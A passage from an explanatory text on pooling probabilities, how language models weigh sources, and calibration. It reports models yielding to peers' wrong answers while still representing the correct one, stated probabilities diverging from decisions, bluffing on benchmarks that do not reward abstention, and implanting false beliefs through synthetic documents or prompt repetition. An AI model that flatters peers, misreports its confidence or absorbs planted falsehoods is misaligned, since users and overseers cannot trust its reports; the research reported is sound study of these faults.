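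When forecasters aren't calibrated, the average of their probabilities may not need to be moved closer to 0 or 1. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts because it tends to make them less confident. If the forecasts are too similar, however, the average remains overconfident.

### When pushing does harm

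Extremizing is dangerous when sources share their evidence. Suppose ten news articles all rely on one press release, and each gives the claim a probability of 0.8. If such claims are true 80 per cent of the time, 0.8 is the right answer, but multiplying the ten odds gives about a million to one. Under the penalty used in pretraining, the average penalty is 0.50 for an answer of 0.8 and 0.69 for an answer of 0.5, which ignores the articles. It is 2.77 for the multiplied answer, because one claim in five is false and each false claim incurs a very large penalty.

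Probabilities are harder to combine when the sources share only part of their evidence, because the right γ can vary from claim to claim. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each had one shared and one private observation. No fixed γ could recover the correct probabilities, and the best one, 1.2, still left a measurable loss.

For example, suppose two sources start from even odds. Both see a shared observation that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each also sees a private one that is right 75 per cent of the time. If all three observations support the claim, each source multiplies 4 by 3 and reports odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. The correct odds are 4 × 3 × 3, or 36 to 1, so it is right to push their average moderately further from one half. Now suppose the shared observation supports the claim and both private ones oppose it. Each source reports odds of 4 to 3,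 a probability of 0.57. The correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, so pushing their average further from one half makes the answer worse.

### The cost of the wrong rule

Tammet and colleagues also measured how much each mismatch adds to the penalty used in pretraining, with base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit. The table gives the average extra penalty compared with someone who knows the correct probability.

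| Situation | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative | Always answering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Separate evidence, reported accurately | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Separate evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

Averaging separate evidence loses 0.089 bits per question. At that rate, a gambler who divided his money according to the average on every round would have about 1/478 as much after 100 rounds as one who used the correct probability. Multiplying when only one reading applies is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss across these three situations, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell them apart, although another rule might do better in different simulations.

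Accuracy tests may not detect these differences at all. For two sources with equal weights and even starting odds, all three pools exceed one half exactly when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, so they give the same yes/no answers even when one of them is badly calibrated. The differences matter when a decision depends on a threshold other than one half. For example, if checking an answer costs a fifth as much as publishing a faulty one, an editor should check any answer with more than a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. In the simulation with separate evidence, averaging raised the avoidable cost per answer from 0.165 to 0.182 times the cost of publishing a faulty answer.

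No rule for combining probabilities has a useful worst-case guarantee if nothing is known about how the sources are related. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) compares rules by their regret, the extra squared error compared with someone who knows exactly how the sources got their evidence. If two sources have separate evidence, a form of log-odds pooling keeps the regret below 0.0226 in the worst case, and no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0225. If the sources may be related in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which a rule can achieve by always answering one half.

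An example shows why the guarantee is so poor. Suppose a claim is true if two fair coins land the same way up and false otherwise, and each of two sources sees a different coin. Each source reports 0.5 every time. Someone who saw both coins would know whether the claim is true, but no formula can work that out from two reports of 0.5.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers often pool the answers of several language models, or several answers from one model. The danger in this is that the models may share a bias. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, prove what then happens to estimates of a quantity if a learner multiplies them together as though they were independent. (They call this logarithmic pooling, but each estimate has a weight of one, so in the terms used here it is multiplicative.)

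Suppose the true value is 100 and every estimate is 5 too high, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Pooling 100 estimates gives a value close to 105, with a stated standard deviation of 1. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 103 to 107 and excludes the true value, which the interval from a single estimate would usually include. Adding more estimates narrows the pooled interval but leaves it centred near 105.

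Zou and Liu found biases of this kind when they asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome in housing and medical data. The errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models. At a correlation of 0.92, twenty answers carry as much information as 1.08 independent ones, and in their tests averaging twenty was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the models misread the task and gave each feature's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other features held fixed.

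Models' errors are less similar when they judge short texts, but a panel of models still provides little independent evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were worth only 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

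Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even when the researcher supplied the correct answers. More varied judges might help more, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. Its ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.

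A panel of sources is sometimes less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so their errors resembled a shared misconception and didn't cancel out.

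A developer who has some questions with known answers can correct for part of this. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of open models read each other's reasoning, then added the log-odds of their answers when they agreed and subtracted them when they disagreed. The results were overconfident, so the researchers multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to known answers. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, if two models each give the same answer a probability of 0.8, their combined confidence is 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the discount. For their main method, the discount cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055 with one measure of confidence, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with another.

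### Where a trained model's average fits

Next-word training leads a network towards a linear pool, which is an average of the sources' probabilities weighted by how likely each source is to have written the passage. This is the right rule for predicting text because a passage normally has one author, and the network doesn't know which source that is.

A question about the world is different, because many sources can bear on the same fact. Suppose ten research teams run separate trials of a treatment, start from even odds, and each conclude that it works with probability 0.8. If their papers express that confidence by asserting the claim 80 per cent of the time, a frequency-matching model gives it 0.8, the same as it would after one trial. If the trials are independent, the correct odds come from multiplying the ten teams' odds of 4 to 1, which gives about a million to one. Multiplying was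 badly wrong for the ten articles based on one press release, but the linear pool treats both cases the same way.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For a yes/no answer, sampling at temperature one half has the same effect as extremizing with γ = 2, and the effect is equally strong whether ten teams each ran a trial or ten websites copied the result of a single trial.

A trained network can do more than average when it reads new evidence in a prompt, but it doesn't reliably follow Bayes' rule. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems along with an answer from a user or a software tool. Under Bayes' rule, a model would keep the log-odds from its own calculation at full weight, which is 1, and add the new evidence. The models gave those log-odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, a model that favoured its own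 answer by 16 to 1 would treat this as 4 to 1 before considering the suggestion. Overconfidence would justify some discount, but it doesn't by itself explain why the models gave their own calculations more weight when the suggestion came from a user than when the same value came from a tool.

A better approach is to keep track of the evidence behind each opinion. Tammet and colleagues do this for arguments with uncertain premises. In one example, three arguments for a conclusion share some premises, and the probability that at least one argument holds is 0.898. Combining the arguments two at a time, using only their probabilities and the overlap within each pair, gives 0.832. Listing the premises and counting each shared one once gives the exact figure. A model that answers from documents in its prompt could similarly find the studies that the documents rely on and count each one once. This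 is much harder for claims learned in pretraining, because the penalty never required the model to remember which studies a claim came from.

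## Whether models weigh sources by reliability

A model that can't recall where a claim came from could still weigh its sources sensibly if training made it absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether training can do this.

### Labels that the training text bears out

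The training data used facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. Some texts were questions and answers about an alias, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra", but with one of two random six-character tags in place of the word "Define". Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers about that alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might equate "abc" with Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK.

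The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages. The first stage used about 1,000 definitions with each tag, along with the questions and answers. The second used only definitions, all of them for new aliases. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, using questions without tags. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but its answers still fitted the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned which texts to learn from although nobody had designed the training to teach it that.

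They describe the effect as small but significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model made less use of the unreliable definitions when it answered questions, even though it had predicted both kinds equally well during training, so it hadn't simply memorised one kind better. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a label in the test question indicated whose habits the network should imitate. Here the label appeared only in the training text, and it affected how much the model learned from that text.

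The effect also depended on how often each tag was right. When the researchers made each tag right half the time, the model ignored the tags, and the gap widened as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag 5 per cent, the model relied more on the reliable tag's false definitions than on the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the former and supported the latter. This tendency would benefit a website that sells joint supplements and is right about everything except its own product.

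The effect also grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at one billion parameters. This is partly because the experiment relies on what the model has already learned. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with the answers. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller network that they trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers, so the effect doesn't require a large pretrained model.

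Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag, which the model had never seen. When the researchers asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on definitions with this unknown tag than on those with the reliable one, even though a sensible learner would trust an unknown source less than one with a perfect record. This result remains unexplained, and the order reversed when the researchers trained the model on everything in a single stage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favour a good one.

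The model probably discounts unreliable definitions while it learns, not when it answers. After the first stage, the parameter updates for a reliable definition and for its questions were closer in direction than they were for an unreliable one, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's activity on a question, which tag had introduced the alias. It failed when the definitions used the standard word order, which suggests that the model wasn't recalling the tag to decide whether to believe the definition. Such a model would keep distrusting a definition without retaining the reason, which would make a mistake hard to correct.

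Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment in *Taken out of context*, using labels that look more like real sources. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one outlet or the other. The researchers trained GPT-3 on this text and then asked it about the other 20 chatbots.

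| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 clearly learned which outlet to follow, but the table doesn't show how strongly it trusted that outlet. If its degree of belief had matched the record in the third row, it would have given TechNews's version a probability of 0.75. It would still have given TechNews's answer every time if it always chose the more probable version. GPT-3 also only had to repeat a description. Early tests in which it had to behave the way the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

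These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. They also counted a source as reliable if the rest of the training text agreed with it, a limitation that newer models wouldn't remove. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

### Documents that announce they are false

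Later work on a larger model found much less sensitivity to sources. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, the model came to believe them about equally whether the documents named famous real experts and institutions, believable fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

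Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false. The disclaimers weakened the model's belief only in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, and had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model noticed the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. It also learned from the documents without disclaimers, even though it rated them as highly synthetic on most topics.

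One kind of warning did work when it came at the start of a conversation. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction and asked about the facts, the model didn't believe them. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief without eliminating it. A network can lower its training penalty on such conversations by learning what to write when told to pretend, without changing its other answers. In principle it could handle documents with disclaimers the same way, and it isn't clear why the model didn't. Slocum and colleagues suggest that pretending gives the model a separate role, and that the training changes this role rather than the model's ordinary character.

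These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. In the experiments with tags and news outlets, the training text included many examples of each label being right or wrong. Nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training text confirmed what a famous university said or contradicted a document with a disclaimer, so the model had only its pretraining from which to learn how informative those signs were.

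The amount of text may also matter. If a disclaimer made each document count half as much, the 40,000 documents would still have had the effect of 20,000, more than most of the false claims needed. A discount should show up first in the least plausible claims, which needed the most documents, and it did. Repeating the experiment with about 2,000 documents per claim would test this explanation. If it is right, labels and disclaimers could still make a difference for claims that appear in only a few places, but they would offer little protection against a coordinated campaign.

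### Sources named in the prompt

A model has an easier task when the prompt names the source, because it can use any information it has about that source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country and year, and recorded its reply. Then they told the model that a particular news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They used 132 real news sites, chosen so that popular and obscure sites were equally likely to be reliable, according to a composite of existing ratings.

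Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, a site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models moved. The rank correlation between the two was 0.03, where 1 would mean that models always moved further for more reliable sites and 0 that reliability made no difference. The correlation with popularity was about twice as strong, at 0.07, but popularity still explained only about half a per cent of the variation. The popularity measure was based on links between websites, much like the PageRank scores that bore almost no relation to accuracy in Google's study.

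The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the "mini" versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Larger and newer models were better at recognising which figures would make their answers more accurate, and at keeping a correct answer when shown a false one, but they were no better at telling sources apart.

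| Model | Correlation of change with source's reliability | Correlation of change with gain in accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

The first column could be low simply because it pools questions whose answers differ enormously in size. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same kind of error. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51 or 52 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. That score counts a tie as half a win, and models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials. Even if half the pairs were ties, a score of 52 per cent would mean that the more reliable site won only 54 per cent of the rest.

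A better objection is that the ratings measure how trustworthy a site's news is, which may have little bearing on whether it has the right figure for Angola's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984. A careful reader might give all news sites similar weight on such a question. That makes the low scores less damning, though it wouldn't explain why popularity counted for more than reliability. The wording of the prompt probably didn't cause the low scores, since two of the models did no better when the researchers said that a web search had confirmed what the site said, or presented the figure as a retrieved passage.

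Models also handled outside claims worst on the subjects they knew least about, where they most needed to judge the source. The more accurate a model's first answers on a set of questions, the more often its changes were improvements.

Models do respond to broader differences between sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the model's probabilities changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

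These preferences are consistent with the results on real news sites. A model needs only general knowledge to tell a government agency from an anonymous user, and the prompt supplies the circulation figures, but telling one news site from another requires knowledge of each site's record. Both studies suggest that models can roughly identify a source's type and prominence, but beyond that have little ability to judge how often it is right.

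Even the rough preferences gave way to repetition. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways:

| What the model read in support of the users' version | New source? | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | yes | 34 points |
| One table that named two users | yes | 6 points |
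| Two identical tables from the same user | no | 30 points |

Every model switched to the users' version in the first and last cases, but the models stayed with the government's in the second. Repeating the same user's table moved the models about five times as far as putting a second user's name on it, although only the second user could have added any evidence. Repetition in a prompt therefore works much as it does in a training corpus, but anyone who can place two copies of a page in the search results can exploit it immediately.

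Models do much better when the prompt spells out how often a source has been right. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two men forecast the level of the river. The prompt included a log of 20 weeks of forecasts and results, in which one man had been right 18 times and the other 10. Guan then asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one man or the other endorsed them. The table shows how much more the models believed a claim when it came from the better forecaster.

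| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for the first column. If a forecast starts at even odds and the forecasters' records are a fair guide, it should be 90 per cent likely when the better forecaster makes it and 50 per cent likely when the other does, a gap of 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 came close to that gap. GPT-5's gap was only half as large, perhaps because it misread the log. Guan ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and when asked how many forecasts the better forecaster had got right, it gave an average of 14.25 instead of 18. For a forecaster with that record, Bayes'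 rule would give a gap of about 21 points.

The other columns concern claims about matters such as why a fever keeps returning to the village. The natural explanation was the state of the goat pens, and the spiritual one was spirits from the burial ground. Five of the six models gave the forecaster's record some weight on natural causes, and two of them gave it as much weight there as on the river itself. That seems too much, since a man who can forecast a river may know nothing about fevers. The record got almost no weight on spiritual causes. The very low probabilities the models initially gave spiritual claims don't fully explain this. When Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, they rated the spiritual claims much higher, but four of the five models still gave the record more weight on natural claims than on spiritual ones.

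Models also respond to whether a source suits its subject, though not always as people do. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries found obscure New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. When Guan gave models the same statements, most leaned toward the spiritual leader, but they mostly switched to the scientist when given statements in the vocabulary of physics. Both sets of statements were meaningless, so the models were responding to how well the speaker matched the style.

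### Getting models to use what they know about sources

Models that can use a track record but give real outlets almost equal weight may lack information about the outlets' records, or they may have some and fail to use it. To distinguish these possibilities, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers more for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with expert ratings, so the models had some information about the sites that their unprompted answers hardly reflected. With this prompt, the size of a change correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating, but still only at 0.09 with the expert rating.

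The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how well the models applied their knowledge. They saw the claim before they rated the site, so an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the change in their answers. That would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that the models knew the site's record. Asking for the rating before revealing the claim would keep the claim from affecting the rating. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating made them more sensitive to reliability, but it also made them change their answers too much and abandon correct ones more often.

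Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged and trained a second copy to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the first copy gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating a social media user's table from 33 points to 7. The training examples had involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the training also worked for new kinds of source.

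Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would have worked equally well in this experiment. But copies on the web often differ in wording, and a filter that removed every restatement would also remove independent confirmation. The fine-tuning is also limited, because it makes a model stick to its original preferences, good or bad.

Developers could also act earlier, by putting each document's web address at the top during pretraining, so the network would not have to guess from the style who was writing. In the invented example about cracking knuckles, a medical handbook's address could raise the claim's probability from 0.415 to 0.95. Someone could later put the same address in a prompt to get the handbook's answer. There is some evidence that labels help a network learn. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a fixed string at the start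 of useful documents led a model to answer questions about them better. But "useful" there referred to how often documents about the subject appeared, not to whether they agreed with other text.

Addresses could also do harm. A network that always sees an address gets less practice at working out the source from the text alone, so it might do worse than an ordinary network on the short questions without addresses that most users type. Leaving the address off some training documents should reduce this risk. But an address only identifies the source, so someone still has to work out how much trust that source deserves.

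None of these experiments shows that a model ends up with more true beliefs when it weighs its sources better. Schuster and colleagues invented the facts in their tables, so neither version was right, and a preference for government agencies could reflect good judgment or just deference. Ashkinaze and colleagues used questions with real answers, but they assigned the figures to the sites at random, and four in five figures were false whichever site supplied them. A model that always followed the reliable sites would have scored well on their measure but adopted as many falsehoods as one that followed the unreliable sites. A test of accuracy would need claims that the sources had really made, on questions whose answers have since been established.

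## How to report a belief when sources disagree

Once a model has formed a degree of belief, it has to put that belief into words. Suppose four equally reliable trials have tested a treatment. Two found that it works and two found that it doesn't, so the model's degree of belief that the treatment works is 0.5. The model can report this in four ways.

| Form of report | Example | What it leaves out |
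|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The treatment works." | All the doubt |
| Probability | "There is a 50 per cent chance that it works." | Whether anyone has tested it |
| Attribution | "Two trials found that it works, and two found that it doesn't." | How far the model trusts each trial |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether it works." | Everything the model has read about it |

The assertion is dishonest, because it expresses much more confidence than the model has. The other three are honest but incomplete.

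Accurate attribution can still mislead. Suppose the manufacturer ran the two favourable trials, and the model gives each of them a reliability of 0.6 and each of the other two 0.9. With even starting odds, the odds that the treatment works are now 1.5²/9², or 1 to 36, and the degree of belief falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The sentence "Two trials found that it works, and two found that it doesn't" is still accurate, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the question is open. A better report would add that the manufacturer ran the favourable trials and that the treatment probably doesn't work.

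### Two kinds of 0.5

A model could also give a probability of 0.5 that an untested treatment works, but this belief should respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to trials of this kind having a reliability of 0.9 or 0.6. A first favourable trial of the untested treatment should then raise the probability that it works to the average of the two, 0.75.

The disagreement among the treatment's four trials is evidence about their reliability. If their reliability is 0.9, the probability of two right results and two wrong ones is proportional to 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. If it is 0.6, the probability is proportional to 0.6² × 0.4², or 0.0576. The chance that their reliability is 0.9 therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.12, and a fifth trial in favour should raise the degree of belief only to 0.64.

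The user's next step also differs, because an untested treatment needs a trial, while conflicting trials need someone to find out why they conflict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty that more information would reduce, which calls for a search, and uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question, for which it recommends abstaining. Conflicting trials can involve either kind. If two of them tested young patients and two tested old ones, "Does it work?" has no single answer, and the model should report that instead of giving a probability.

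An honest report should therefore describe the evidence as well as give the number. Statements such as "Four good trials split evenly" or "I found no trials" are short enough to add to almost any answer.

### Scoring a stated probability

A developer who wants honest probabilities needs a way of grading them that doesn't reward exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If a model believes a claim to degree b and states the probability q, its expected score is

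b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q = b. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. If a model believes a claim to degree 0.7, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.5, and 0.30 if it states 1. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward a model for misreporting its belief. Suppose the model assigns a claim probability b but reports q, and the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The expected penalty is then b + q(1 − 2b). For any b above one half, this falls as q rises, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

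The Brier score also rewards a model for telling true claims from false ones, which measures of calibration alone don't do. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true. One model gives every claim a probability of 0.7. Another gives 0.9 to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.15 against 0.21.

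### When to abstain

Most tests of language models use neither score. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students who bluff in exams marked this way. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for one author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

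Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns c − k(1 − c) on average, which beats the zero for abstaining when

c > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

(The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a confidence of 0.7 should answer when the penalty is 2, because its expected gain is 0.1 points, and abstain when the penalty is 3, because its expected loss is 0.2. By varying the penalty, an examiner can check whether the model answers and abstains when it should, without asking it for a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such tests open-rubric evaluations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,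 the later journal version of the same work.

This threshold depends only on the penalty for a mistake, and is unrelated to the much higher acceptance thresholds that keep a large set of claims consistent. It also applies only when there is an answer key. On a disputed question, the examiner may have no better standard for marking answers than the most common view.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

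Developers can build a proper scoring rule into training as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the model gives an answer along with its confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability c of being right, the expected reward is c² − (q − c)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer with the highest c and stating q = c.

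Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the part that rewards correct answers, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a result close to this. Training on the Brier score alone produced an average calibration error below 0.01, but an accuracy of 0.55 per cent. A small Qwen 3 model trained this way declined to answer about 94 per cent of the questions. Three other rewards in the same comparison kept accuracy between 63 and 68 per cent, with calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.12.

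The choice of scoring rule matters too. If the logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, a model with an even chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, for an honest answer. It could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

*SanSi* (2026) uses a simpler reward, the answer's correctness score minus the probability the model gave that answer. On average, this changes the parameters in the same direction as the Brier score would. It gave a lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training in all three runs, with accuracy within one percentage point.

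### Calibration after fine-tuning

In ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such reward, calibration usually gets worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the average gap between the probabilities a model gave to the options and how often those options were right. In the chat format that most people use, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 68 to 73 per cent, but also the average gap from 0.06 to 0.22. The gap grew much less in some models than in others, from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

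The fine-tuned models were still worse calibrated than the originals when asked to state their confidence, whether they gave a percentage or chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

The overconfidence depends partly on who appears to have given the answer. The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error, and any user can do this. But the models hadn't chosen these answers, since the researchers tested all four options. Moving the answer may also help only because it lowers confidence, in which case it would worsen the calibration of a model that wasn't overconfident.

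Another change to training, label smoothing, teaches the model to put slightly less than full probability on each word of the example answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that this reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

Current commercial models may be better or worse calibrated than these six. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the published reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no measurement of calibration.

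### Gaps between beliefs and reports

A calibrated report can still be dishonest, so researchers also compare what models state with other signs of what they believe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* makes this comparison on four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and then, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

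Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 that patients in two groups are ill but diagnoses only the first group, and more of the first group turn out to be ill. Its diagnoses then contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. The test looks for this pattern without assuming anything about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

All 16 combinations of model and task showed the pattern, so the stated probability never fully captured what guided the decision. But the gap was often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Like Smolin and Wilder's method, the test would miss a model that made its decisions fit a false stated probability.

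Looking inside the network partly avoids this problem. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had four open models complete statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". After a model answered correctly, three simulated peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The models switched to the peers' answer between 8 and 90 per cent of the time.

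The researchers then checked whether the network's activity still represented "Spain", a word nobody in the conversation had used. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original country or city ranked among the 100 most strongly represented words more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid each model's first answer from it, the difference was at least 25 points in all four.

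So a model can change its answer while keeping the premise that led to the original one. Ni and Zou don't call this premise a belief, because the networks also represented the premise behind the peers' answer, and a network that represents both Spain and Italy hasn't necessarily settled on either. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models that have read each other's answers as evidence that they were all persuaded.

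### Training a model to assert what it disbelieves

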